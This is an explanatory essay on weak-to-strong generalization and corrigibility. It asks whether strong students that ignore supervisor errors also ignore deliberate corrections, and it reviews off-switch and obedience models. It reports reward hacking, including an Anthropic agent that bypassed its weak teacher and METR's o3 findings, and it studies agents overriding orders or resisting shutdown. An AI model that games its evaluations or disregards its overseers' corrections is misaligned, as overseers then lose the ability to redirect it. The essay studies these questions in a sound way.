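# Does a strong model that ignores its supervisor's mistakes also ignore its supervisor's intentions?

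## Two explanations for a student that ignores its supervisor's mistakes

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model, the *student*, learns from the answers of a less capable *supervisor* and becomes more accurate than that supervisor. The supervisor may be a person or another model. Besides answers (labels), it may provide rewards, instructions or *reasoning traces*, the written intermediate steps that lead to an answer. Training pushes the student to reproduce all of this, including the mistakes, yet the student often becomes more accurate than its supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a theoretical paper about choosing among several weak supervisors, describes this effect as both counter-intuitive and common.

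To outperform its supervisor, the student has to disagree with it where the supervisor is wrong. It may disagree because it has worked out what the supervisor intended, or because it kept an answer it already favoured, which happened to be right. The student behaves the same under both explanations when the supervisor makes a mistake, but differently when the student is wrong and the supervisor is trying to change its answer.

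### Small models in the place of people

Most interest in the effect comes from a worry about oversight. Developers steer current models largely through human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces what they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether that code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's plain-language account of the same work, calls people in that position "weak supervisors".

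Burns and colleagues could not experiment on models far beyond human ability, so they built an analogue in which a small language model plays the human and a large one plays the system that humans can no longer check. They fine-tuned the small model (trained it further on one task) with correct labels and let it label fresh examples. They then fine-tuned the large model on those imperfect labels. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. The comparison gives a score, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

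PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels − supervisor accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well with flawed labels as it would have with correct ones. Burns and colleagues found positive values in nearly every setting they tried, though the values varied widely. Researchers still use PGR to measure progress. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on known methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days.

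The analogy between a small model supervising a large one and humans supervising future models is imperfect in two ways. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say, including their mistakes, whereas nobody pretrained the large models in the experiment to predict small ones. Copying the supervisor may therefore be a bigger danger when the supervisor is human. Also, a small classifier has no intent beyond its labels, so the experimenters used the correct answers they wanted as a stand-in for what the supervisor meant.

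### An aim about the supervisor, a method about the student

Burns and colleagues give two different aims in a sentence motivating one of their training methods. The first is to push the student towards what the pretrained model "already internally knows", and the second is for the student to "learn the intent of the supervisor, but not to imitate its mistakes". The method itself follows the first aim. It adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels.

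So the aim is for the student to do what the supervisor wants, but the method relies on the student's existing beliefs. This achieves the aim if those beliefs match what the supervisor wants and works against it if they don't. OpenAI's account contrasts a student that follows the supervisor's "underlying intent" with one that copies the supervisor's errors, but it leaves out a student that avoids the errors without following the intent.

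Four definitions make the difference measurable.

- The *prior* is what the student would answer or do without this supervision, and how strongly it leans that way.
- A *supervisor error* is a supervised answer or step that the supervisor did not intend, or would retract on seeing it was wrong.
- A *deliberate correction* is a supervised answer or step that departs from the student's prior because the supervisor wants the student to change.
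- The *uptake rate* is the share of cases, among those where supervision conflicts with the prior, in which the student adopts the supervised answer.

Take a company that trains a model to sort customer messages into urgent and routine. A labeller mis-clicks and marks a harmless query as urgent: a supervisor error. The same labeller marks every message about one kettle as urgent, because the company has just recalled it, while the model would have called those messages routine: deliberate corrections. In the training file the two look alike, each a label that the student's prior contradicts. What separates them is whether the labeller would take the label back. (Someone can also insist on a change for a reason that turns out false, such as a recall that never happened. If they would drop the label on learning this, it is an error.)

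### Three kinds of student

In the **intent-tracking explanation**, the student ignores errors because it infers what the supervisor wants. If so, uptake should be low on errors and high on corrections. This is plausible for a language model, since human-written text contains a lot of information about what people mean when they express themselves badly.

On the **prior-driven explanation**, the student ignores errors because it falls back on its prior whenever the supervision conflicts with that prior. Uptake should then be equally low for errors and for corrections that the student resists as strongly. (Neither explanation's name is standard in the literature.) Several accounts of weak-to-strong generalization lean towards this explanation. In a Bayesian reading from the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the training data favour the weak model's rough heuristics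 over the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) discusses a related hypothesis, that the weak labels draw out knowledge the student gained in pretraining rather than teaching it entirely new abilities.

The third possibility is **imitation**, where the student reproduces the supervisor's answers, errors included, and uptake of both the supervisor's mistakes and its intentions is high. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of 0.

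Real students may well combine the two explanations. For example, a student can use the labels to find out *which task* the supervisor has in mind, then answer every item from what it already believed. It has learned part of the supervisor's intent, the choice of task, but will still ignore every correction within that task. EleutherAI describes a process that relies on the student even more, in which a student relabels its own training data and a fresh copy learns from the result, over and over. This process might settle on whatever function is most salient to the student, whether or not it relates to the original task. The team tried only two rounds, and accuracy did not consistently improve.

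A prior-driven student may also accept corrections when its prior against them is weak, so a set of easy corrections would make it look responsive. A fair comparison uses corrections and errors that the student's prior opposes about equally strongly. The *intent contrast* is the uptake rate on deliberate corrections minus the uptake rate on these matched errors. It is 1 for a pure intent-tracker and 0 for both a pure imitator and a purely prior-driven student, which can be distinguished by their overall uptake.

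### One hundred items

Suppose a test has 100 items, and "correct" means the answer the supervisor intends. On 70 items, the supervisor's label and the student's prior agree and are correct. They conflict on the other 30. The supervisor made an error on 20 of these, where the prior is correct, and deliberately corrected a wrong prior on the other 10. The supervisor scores 70 + 10 = 80. Assume the same student would score 100 if trained on correct labels.

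| Student | Errors adopted (of 20) | Corrections adopted (of 10) | Score (of 100) | PGR | Score without the corrections (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 20 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 70 |
| Prior-driven | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Intent-tracking | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 90 |

The prior-driven student beats its supervisor by ten points and recovers half the gap without adopting any of the supervisor's corrections. A PGR of 0.5 also doesn't show that a student is prior-driven. In this example, PGR = 0.5 + 0.5*c* − *e*, where *c* is the fraction of corrections the student adopts and *e* is the fraction of errors it copies. A student that adopts all ten corrections and copies ten of the twenty errors therefore gets 0.5 as well. PGR alone can't determine *c* and *e*, which are the rates a supervisor would want to know.

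Without the ten corrections, the supervisor scores 70 out of 90 on the test, and the prior-driven student and the intent-tracker both score 90, a PGR of 1 each. No analysis of their answers on this shortened test could tell the two students apart, because their answers are identical. There are also settings where the two explanations provably fit everything one can observe. Ordinary benchmarks are closer to the shortened test than to the full one. They contain items where a small supervisor is right and the large student's prior is wrong, but nobody included those items as corrections, and average accuracy doesn't count them separately.

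A strong model can score highly without a supervisor. One of Anthropic's agents noticed that the most common answer to each problem in a set of maths tasks was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, details a legitimate method from the same project that uses the weak labels but estimates how far to trust each one. Where a label looks unreliable, the method falls back on the strong model's prior. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences but brought no gain beyond noise on a production-scale model. The estimate draws on the weak teacher's confidence and on whether the label agrees with the strong model's leaning. Neither signal shows whether a label was deliberate, and a label that corrects the strong model disagrees with its leaning by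 definition.

### Why the ten corrections matter

Judged by accuracy alone, the prior-driven student does better than both the supervisor and the imitator. The conflicting labels contain two errors for every correction, so ignoring them all is better than following them all. If there were as many corrections as errors, the student would only match its supervisor, and if there were more corrections than errors, it would do worse.

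Accuracy also weights every item equally, although some items matter more for oversight. A supervisor sometimes needs to change what a model does where the model is confident, because a fact is out of date, a policy has changed, or earlier training left a bad habit. Such cases may be rare. If human supervisors are much weaker than the model, most of their disagreements with it may be their own mistakes, and a student that ignores all of them will have high average accuracy but be impossible to redirect. A student that imitates its supervisor accepts every correction, but it can perform no better than the supervisor.

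EleutherAI's team concludes from its results that even when a model happens to generalize in the desired direction, someone has to verify this against a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. That signal could be a set of *anchor labels*, which are known to express the intended target and are used to check or calibrate the other labels. To test how the student handles corrections, some anchor labels would have to contradict its prior. If the student already agreed with all of them, the check would repeat the 90-item test.

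### Registering an intention and acting on it

A student may show low uptake on corrections because it never registered that the supervisor wanted something different, or because it registered this and answered as before. The uptake rate can't distinguish these causes because it measures only what the student did. Intent-tracking requires the student to both detect a correction and act on it, so a student that detects a correction and then overrides it still behaves like a prior-driven one.

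The same ambiguity arises in *Language2Drive* (2026), a study of driving models that take spoken-style instructions. If every scene in the training data comes with one expert trajectory and one instruction describing it, a model can learn to predict the action from the scene alone. But a trained model that carries out one request and fails at another may have told the two apart and been unable to execute one of them, so the failure doesn't show that it ignored the words.

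Researchers can sometimes check a model's internal activations to see whether it represents an intention. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, gave language models messages in which someone shares a thing they have made. The opening clause set whether the sender wanted acknowledgement or criticism, and the closing words were identical. In a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) separated the two intents perfectly, on phrasings absent from the probe's training. Yet when the sender wanted acknowledgement, the model's default replies gave only that 65% of the time, and the rest offered unrequested feedback. Three of six models showed this gap. Kwon suggests that different habits of offering feedback may explain the split between models as well as differences in ability do. In that case, a prior would have overridden an intention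 the model had represented.

This is one independent researcher's preprint on small and mid-sized models, and it concerns replies to messages rather than training on labels. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model understood it. Still, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports the same pattern. A classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B almost always ranked hazardous medical cases above harmless ones (98.2% on a measure where 50% is chance), while the model's written answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The two percentages measure different things, so the 53-point gap the paper computes between them isn't meaningful, but the model clearly missed hazards that its activations distinguished.

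The remedy depends on the cause. A student that has not registered a correction may need clearer supervision, such as more examples or a stated reason. If it has registered the correction, further explanation may or may not help. In Kwon's experiments, an explicit instruction closed the gap about as well as direct intervention on the activations did. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports less encouraging results. OpenAI's model o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether a plan it had produced fitted the user's intention, and on another task an instruction to solve the problem the intended way barely changed its behaviour.

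## What disagreement with a supervisor can and cannot reveal

Even a student that infers its supervisor's intentions as well as it can from the labels will ignore some deliberate corrections. We can identify these corrections with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence.

### One contrary label

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. Before seeing any label, the student is 99% sure that the supervisor wants A, so its odds are 99 to 1. The supervisor then labels the question B. This supervisor errs 20% of the time, whichever answer it intends, so a B label turns up with probability 0.2 if it wants A and 0.8 if it wants B. The label is four times as likely in the second case, and the student's odds on A fall by a factor of four:

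99 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 24.75

At 24.75 to 1 the student is still about 96% sure of A, so it keeps its answer. In general, if the student's confidence is *p* and the supervisor's accuracy is *a*, the odds on the student's own answer after one contrary label are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)/*a*

This is greater than 1 exactly when *p* is greater than *a*. The student keeps its prior whenever its confidence exceeds the supervisor's accuracy.

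Every step of this calculation concerns what the supervisor wants, so the student is tracking intent. Yet on a single label it behaves just like a prior-driven student. It ignores the B label whether the label was a slip or the supervisor meant it, so its intent contrast on isolated labels like this one is 0. The contrast can rise above 0 only if something makes corrections look different from slips.

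One such thing is a known error rate. Suppose someone has checked the labels and found that only one in a thousand is wrong. The odds in favor of A become 99 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.099, and the student's confidence in A drops to about 9%. An intent-tracker now switches to B, while a student that falls back on its prior still answers A.

An ordinary training file doesn't include its error rate, though, so the student would have to estimate it. The obvious way is to count how often the labels contradict answers the student is sure of, but this makes a supervisor who issues many corrections look unreliable. The student's 99% confidence also has to be accurate. If the supervisor wants a different answer in 10% of the cases where the student is 99% sure, the student will ignore too many labels.

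It's also unclear how closely real training resembles this calculation, since fine-tuning rewards the student for predicting the label, mistakes included. (Some training methods build the supervisor's error rate into the objective; the section on students trained on a weaker model's labels describes one.)

### Several labels that express one rule

Corrections often come in groups, like the "urgent" labels on messages about the recalled kettle. Suppose the student assigns a 99% probability to all such messages being routine and 1% to all of them being urgent. If the labeller's slips are independent and occur 20% of the time, each "urgent" label divides the odds in favour of "routine" by four. After three labels the odds are 99/64, about 1.5 to 1, so the student still favours "routine". A fourth label lowers them to 99/256, about 0.39 to 1, and the student switches to "urgent". If the messages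 were in fact routine, the probability of the labeller getting all four wrong would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

The argument fails if the slips are not independent. A labeller who has misread the guidelines will put the same wrong label on every kettle message. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some shared fault turns all of these labels to "urgent" regardless of what the company wants. Then the labels are at most twenty times as likely if the company wants the change as if it doesn't, so the odds against the company wanting it can't fall below 99/20, about 5 to 1, however many labels there are. Repetition alone can overturn a 99% prior only if the chance of a shared fault is below about 1%. Consistency can therefore distinguish a correction from random slips, but not from a systematic error. To tell those two apart, the student needs other evidence, such as a stated reason or a label from someone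 who didn't use the same guidelines.

### When disagreement guarantees improvement

Experimenters rarely know a student's odds, but they can measure how far its answers are from the labels it trained on. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this distance the *misfit* and prove that, under two assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least that amount.

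Their setting is numerical prediction, with every distance measured as a mean squared difference. The student has a set of functions to choose from and picks the one closest to the supervisor's labels. The first assumption is that this set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds when fine-tuning adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. The second is that the set contains the target, the function that gives the correct answers. Then

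student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

In the geometric proof, the labels are a point outside the set, the student is the nearest point inside it, and the target is another point inside it. Because the set is convex, a small step from the student towards the target stays inside it. That step can't end closer to the labels, because the student is already the nearest point. The angle at the student between the lines to the labels and to the target is therefore at least a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the target is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which is the inequality above.

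For example, let each input have two unrelated features, *u* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1 half the time, and let the student use only *u*. The target is *u* and the supervisor's labels are 2*u* + 2*v*. The supervisor's error is 1² + 2² = 5. The student's closest fit to the labels is 2*u*, which has a misfit of 4 and an error of 1.

The student dropped the mistake involving *v* because it could not express it, but copied the mistake involving *u* in full. Whether the student copies a label depends on whether its set can express that label, and intention plays no part. A student that could express everything would have a misfit of 0 and imitate its supervisor perfectly.

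In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit. They raise the possibility of looking for supervisors with whom the strong model has a large misfit, since these would produce the largest gains. That would be good advice only if the target is within the student's set.

### When the target lies outside the student's reach

If the target is instead *u* + 2*v*, with the same labels and student as in the example, then the supervisor wants the *v* part. The student still learns 2*u*, and the misfit is still 4. But the supervisor's error is now 1 and the student's is 5, so the student is worse than the labels it was trained on.

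Charikar and colleagues prove a second theorem for targets outside the set. It adds an error term of order √ε, where ε is the squared distance between the target and the best function available to the student, along with terms that shrink as the number of labels grows. With a small ε the guarantee survives nearly intact, but with a large one it may promise nothing. For a set closed under addition and scaling, such as all linear functions of fixed features, *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives the exact gain:

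gain = (supervisor error that the student filters out) − (squared distance from the target to the student's set)

This is 4 − 0 = 4 in the first version of the example and 0 − 4 = −4 in the second.

The second case may not be rare, even though a large language model can probably represent almost any rule a supervisor has in mind. Brief training and penalties for moving away from the starting point both keep the student near its prior, so a rule that is hard to reach from there may be lost just as *v* was.

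### Two targets that fit the same data

The labels can't show which of the two cases applies. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a short argument for this. Write each supervisor's label as the target plus an error, *g* = *f* + *e*. Pick any function *h*, add it to the target, and subtract it from every supervisor's error:

*g* = (*f* + *h*) + (*e* − *h*)

The labels are the same whether *h* was part of what the supervisors wanted or part of what they got wrong, and so are the students, because they train on those labels. Collecting unlimited unlabelled inputs and training more students therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Comparing supervisors helps only a little, since their disagreements reveal how their errors differ but not the error they all share. For example, if five labellers follow the same outdated guidelines, comparing their labels won't reveal the mistakes those guidelines cause.

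The paper regards this much as elementary. Its contribution is to work out which information is missing and to show that the gap can reverse a practical decision. In its main example the inputs have three independent features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The two supervisors give the labels

*g*₁ = 2*u* + *z* + *v* and *g*₂ = −2*u* + *z* − *v*

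so the students learn 2*u* + *z* and −2*u* + *z*. The target could be either ½*u* + *v* or −½*u* − *v*. For the first supervisor, the errors work out as follows.

| | Target ½*u* + *v* | Target −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |

For the second supervisor, the two columns swap. A student trained on correct labels would have an error of 1 in both worlds and beat both supervisors, so neither world is pathological.

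The student ignores *v* in both worlds. In the first, which is the ignored correction from the previous section, the supervisor had *v* right, so the student has discarded something intended. In the second, which is the ignored error, the supervisor had the sign of *v* wrong, so the student has removed part of a mistake. Because the data are identical in both worlds, any method that sees only the labels must, in one of them, be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps. The best weights for combining the supervisors also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 in the first world to 3/8 and 5/8 in the second.

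### What anchor labels add

An anchor label breaks the tie, because its intent is known. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that surprisingly little information is missing. Let *s* be the student's output and *q* = *g* − *s* the part of the label that the student did not absorb. Then

gain = average of *g*² − average of *s*² − 2 × average of (*f* × *q*)

The first two averages require no knowledge of the target. Only the third does, and it is a single number that measures how far the target agrees with what the student ignored. In the example, *q* is *v*, and the gain is 6 − 5 − 2 × average(*f* × *v*). That average is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so the gains are −1 and 3. Multiplying each anchor label by the value of *v* for that input and averaging the results gives an estimate of average(*f* × *v*).

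The number of anchors needed depends on how noisy they are and how close the gain is to zero. Halving the gain's distance from zero roughly quadruples the number. With many supervisors, the number also depends on whether the student ignores the same thing in each of them. In the paper's simulations, when the ignored parts coincided, 100 to 110 anchors were enough to keep the chance of any wrong verdict to 10%, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the ignored parts were independent, the number needed rose from 175 with 2 supervisors to 749 with 256.

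Randomly drawn anchors may miss every disputed case. If one in a thousand customer messages is about the recalled kettle, there is a 61% chance that 500 random anchors will include none of those messages.

The gain formula and the anchor counts assume squared error and a single linear learner shared by all supervisors, so they cover training a final layer on frozen features but not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. A learner that starts from something other than zero, as a pretrained model does, adds an offset that must be handled separately. The theorem of Charikar and colleagues requires convexity rather than linearity, but the functions a full network can reach don't generally form a convex set. The argument about moving *h* between target and error still applies to any learner whose only evidence is the labels, because such a learner receives the same evidence in both worlds.

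### What pretraining supplies

A pretrained student also has evidence from what it learned about what people usually want. That evidence can favour one target over another, and it helps as long as this supervisor wants the same things.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study this in a nonlinear model where the correct answer depends on the input through one hidden direction. Pretraining gives the student a first guess at that direction from unlabelled data. Without it, on the hard targets they consider, a student with randomly chosen starting weights learns essentially nothing even from correct labels. If the guess is close enough, training on the weak labels moves the student towards the truth. At a distance *d* from the correct direction, the pull towards it is at least

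*d* × (μ*d* − φ)

where μ is the strength of the pull that correct labels would exert and φ bounds the bias the supervisor adds. This is positive only while *d* is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a distance that the supervisor's bias determines.

The proof sets a strict limit for "close enough", between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for the functions Yao and colleagues worked out, though in simulations angles of up to about 50 degrees also worked. They also tested hundreds of checkpoints from the training of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and only the later checkpoints outperformed their supervisors. This fits the view that much of the answer comes from the student's pretraining, which also means that the guarantee no longer applies if the supervisor wants something that pretraining points away from.

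*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that weak-to-strong generalization can occur even without pretraining, in a student whose weights start out random. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) find a simpler way it can happen in linear regression. A supervisor trained with too weak a penalty on large coefficients fits some of the noise in its data, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth that noise away. If the supervisor's penalty was already at or above the best value, the student can't outperform it this way. A student that improves by smoothing has neither worked out an intention nor recalled an answer, so improvement alone is weak evidence for either explanation.

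In a separate, nonlinear model, Moniri and Hassani divide a task into an easy part and a hard part. In their example, holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, vocabulary and grammar are easy but specific to the task, while logical reasoning is hard but useful across tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part. A student that already has the hard part from pretraining learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels and ends up with both. Their proof covers only one training step, and they warn that training too much on the labels can make the student forget the hard part.

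*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses many steps of training in a two-layer network and finds similar roles for pretraining and the weak labels. Pretraining confines each task to a small subspace (a limited set of directions), and training on the weak labels then finds the right direction within one of these subspaces. Features for other tasks survive if those tasks occupy enough of the network.

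In both models, the student learns something new from the labels, so its behavior does not depend only on its prior. But neither model includes a supervisor who wants to replace something the student learned in pretraining. For such a supervisor, the survival of pretrained features would be an obstacle.

### When the student rewrites the labels

A developer can have the strong model rewrite weak labels before training on them. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) analyses this *refinement* by treating a language model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas. The supervisor wants one of these concepts but demonstrates it imperfectly.

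In one of their examples, the student is meant to learn to talk like a pirate, and the question is who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. The weak model, Falcon 7B, wrongly answers in a pirate voice that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5 sees other pirate-style answers in its prompt and writes a replacement label, still in a pirate voice, that correctly names Paul Newman. It has inferred the style from the supervisor and taken the actor's name from its own prior knowledge.

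Fine-tuning directly on the weak labels does worse in their analysis, because the result falls between the weak labels and the pretrained model's predictions, and both are wrong. If the training objective weighs the two equally, the expected squared error is at least a quarter of the weak model's squared bias plus a quarter of the pretrained model's. Giving more weight to either one increases its share of the error and reduces the other's.

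Refinement avoids much of this, but only if the target is a mixture of concepts that the strong model already has. The strong model generates the new labels, so they are limited to mixtures of those concepts.

Some error remains even within this framework. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) use a more general version of it and show that neither refinement nor direct training reaches the target in general, even with unlimited data. In refinement, the strong model must infer the concept from flawed examples, and it usually leaves some weight on the wrong concepts. They construct an idealised alternative that estimates the concepts in the strong model's outputs and in the weak labels separately, then matches them up. This method takes the choice of concept from the supervisor and its content from the strong model.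 It converges on the target if each weak concept resembles its own counterpart more than any other.

A rough version of the matching procedure was tested on a toy persona task with GPT-4o-mini as the student. Direct training made the student's answers less accurate, and refinement kept them accurate but didn't fully transfer the persona. The matching procedure kept the answers accurate and transferred the persona, but its designers doubt that it would be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

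The convergence result assumes that once the concept is fixed, the student's own answers are right. That assumption fails when the supervisor corrects a fact the student has wrong. Suppose the student has outdated information about a product and the supervisor's labels contain the new details. Unless the other examples make the change clear, a student rewriting those labels would probably restore the old details, by the same step that changed John Wayne to Paul Newman.

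## When an agent should follow a fallible overseer

A student that changes John Wayne back to Paul Newman has overruled its supervisor. Researchers in robotics and AI safety have studied when a student should do this. They use small mathematical models in which the student is an agent and the supervisor is a person who gives it orders or can switch it off. The agent's only goal is to satisfy the supervisor's preferences, yet in many of these models it does best by disobeying some orders.

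### Orders as evidence of preferences

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a supervisor who knows her own preferences and an agent that has to learn them from her orders. In each round she orders one action, and the agent either carries it out or does something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as the price and location of a hotel, and the agent doesn't know the weights. The supervisor sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders a given action is proportional to

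exp(value of the action / β)

If β is close to 0, she nearly always orders the best action, and if β is very large, her orders are close to random. At values in between, she makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones.

Suppose an agent that books hotels has seen its supervisor choose the cheapest room on twenty trips, and on the next trip she tells it to book the most expensive one. An obedient agent would do so, but an agent that infers preferences may conclude that she clicked on the wrong row and book the cheapest room again.

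Milli and colleagues define an agent's *autonomy advantage* as the extra value it gains over an agent that follows every order. They prove that the best preference-inferring agent, which averages over the possible weights according to their probability, never has a negative expected advantage. The advantage stays at zero only if the supervisor makes no mistakes. After enough orders, the agent obeys an order only when it is optimal, so it adopts every deliberate correction and no errors, which gives it an intent contrast of 1. If the supervisor makes more mistakes, the agent's eventual advantage is larger, but the agent takes longer to learn because her orders are noisier.

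Averaging over all possible weights takes a lot of computation, so Milli and colleagues also study an agent that picks the single set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable. This *maximum likelihood* agent uses no prior, so it follows the first order it receives as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. An agent with a prior may refuse the same order if its prior strongly favors a different action. In simulations, the maximum likelihood agent started out obedient and became less so as it learned.

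This agent makes it harder to choose between the two explanations of why students ignore errors. It has no prior, so if it ignores the twenty-first hotel order, the first twenty orders are the only reason.

### When the agent's model of the supervisor is wrong

These guarantees assume that the agent has the right model of its supervisor, including how careful she is. An agent that averages over weights will rely too much on its prior if it thinks she makes more mistakes than she does. Misjudging her carefulness doesn't affect the maximum likelihood agent's choices, because a wrong β multiplies all its estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

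Leaving out something the supervisor cares about is more serious. Suppose she has broken her leg and orders a mid-priced hotel because it is the only one with step-free access, but the agent's model contains only price. The agent can only interpret her deliberate correction as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that agents with missing features obey less than they should and can do worse than agents that obey every order. Agents with irrelevant extra features obey more than they would with the right model, but still reach the maximum advantage eventually, so the paper recommends giving the agent too many features rather than too few.

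They also propose a test for missing features. The agent obeys every order during a trial period. For each order, it infers the most likely weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights. The actions should nearly always match, since the weights came from the order. But an agent that considers only price can explain an order for the cheapest or most expensive hotel, not a mid-priced one, because no weight on price makes a mid-priced hotel the best choice. If too many orders fail the check, the agent keeps obeying indefinitely.

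In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this improved results for agents with missing features without worsening long-run results for the others. The test relies on inexplicable orders being rare when the model is right. But a careless supervisor can order the mid-priced hotel by accident, so a failed check doesn't show whether the order was a correction or a mistake.

### The off-switch game

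*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. An agent is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the supervisor. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the supervisor approve it or switch the agent off.

If an agent's action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, acting at once is worth 9 − 1 = 8 on average. A perfect supervisor would approve the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect supervisor is never worse than acting at once, and is better whenever the action could be either good or bad, however confident the agent is.

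Now suppose the supervisor makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, analyse errors of this kind. (In the original paper, errors become rarer as the stakes rise.) In 100 such decisions, the average results are:

| | Good action (+10) | Bad action (−10) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor approves | 72 | 2 |
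| Supervisor switches the agent off | 18 | 8 |

Deferring is now worth 7.2 − 0.2 = 7, less than acting at once. For an error rate *e*, it is worth

9(1 − *e*) − *e* = 9 − 10*e*

This equals 8 when *e* is 0.1, so the agent should defer only if the supervisor errs less than 10% of the time. This threshold equals the agent's own chance of being wrong and matches the threshold for a single contrary label in the previous section.

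The two thresholds match because the possible gain and loss are equal here. If a bad action lost 50 instead of 10, acting would be worth 4 and deferring would be worth 9 − 14*e*, so the agent should defer as long as the overseer's error rate is below about 36%. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example where the possible loss is smaller than the gain. The agent is again 90% sure, but a good action gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5, so the agent stops deferring once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%.

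An agent that acts at once avoids the 18 mistaken shutdowns in the table but loses the 8 correct ones. It would do the same if it asked first and could ignore the answer, because 18 of the 26 shutdown orders would be mistakes. Neth uses this to distinguish deferring from listening. An ideal expected-value maximiser always has reason to listen, because free information never makes it worse off on average, but it may still act as it had already planned.

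Knowledge that the supervisor lacks can also justify acting without her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with a piece of code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs from running the code are:

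| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer. The user makes no reasoning errors here. Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the user knows never needs to defer, and that giving the user more information can make the best policy less deferential.

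### Corrections that the agent doesn't recognise

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite incentives to resist. This definition depends on the creators' judgement, not on the agent's estimate of what they want. An agent that overrides an order because it infers that the order is a mistake may be serving its supervisor well, but it isn't corrigible in that instance. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) add that a corrigible agent must not inappropriately influence the person whose instructions it follows.

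In the off-switch game, willingness to be switched off comes from uncertainty about preferences. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this breaks down if the programmers have made an error in the agent's model. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game, in which an agent tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is.)

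In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the supervisor knows. There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the agent computes the risky action's value as 2 or 54. The risky action then looks better to the agent whatever the supervisor prefers, so no order she gives can change its choice, even if it updates perfectly on everything she does.

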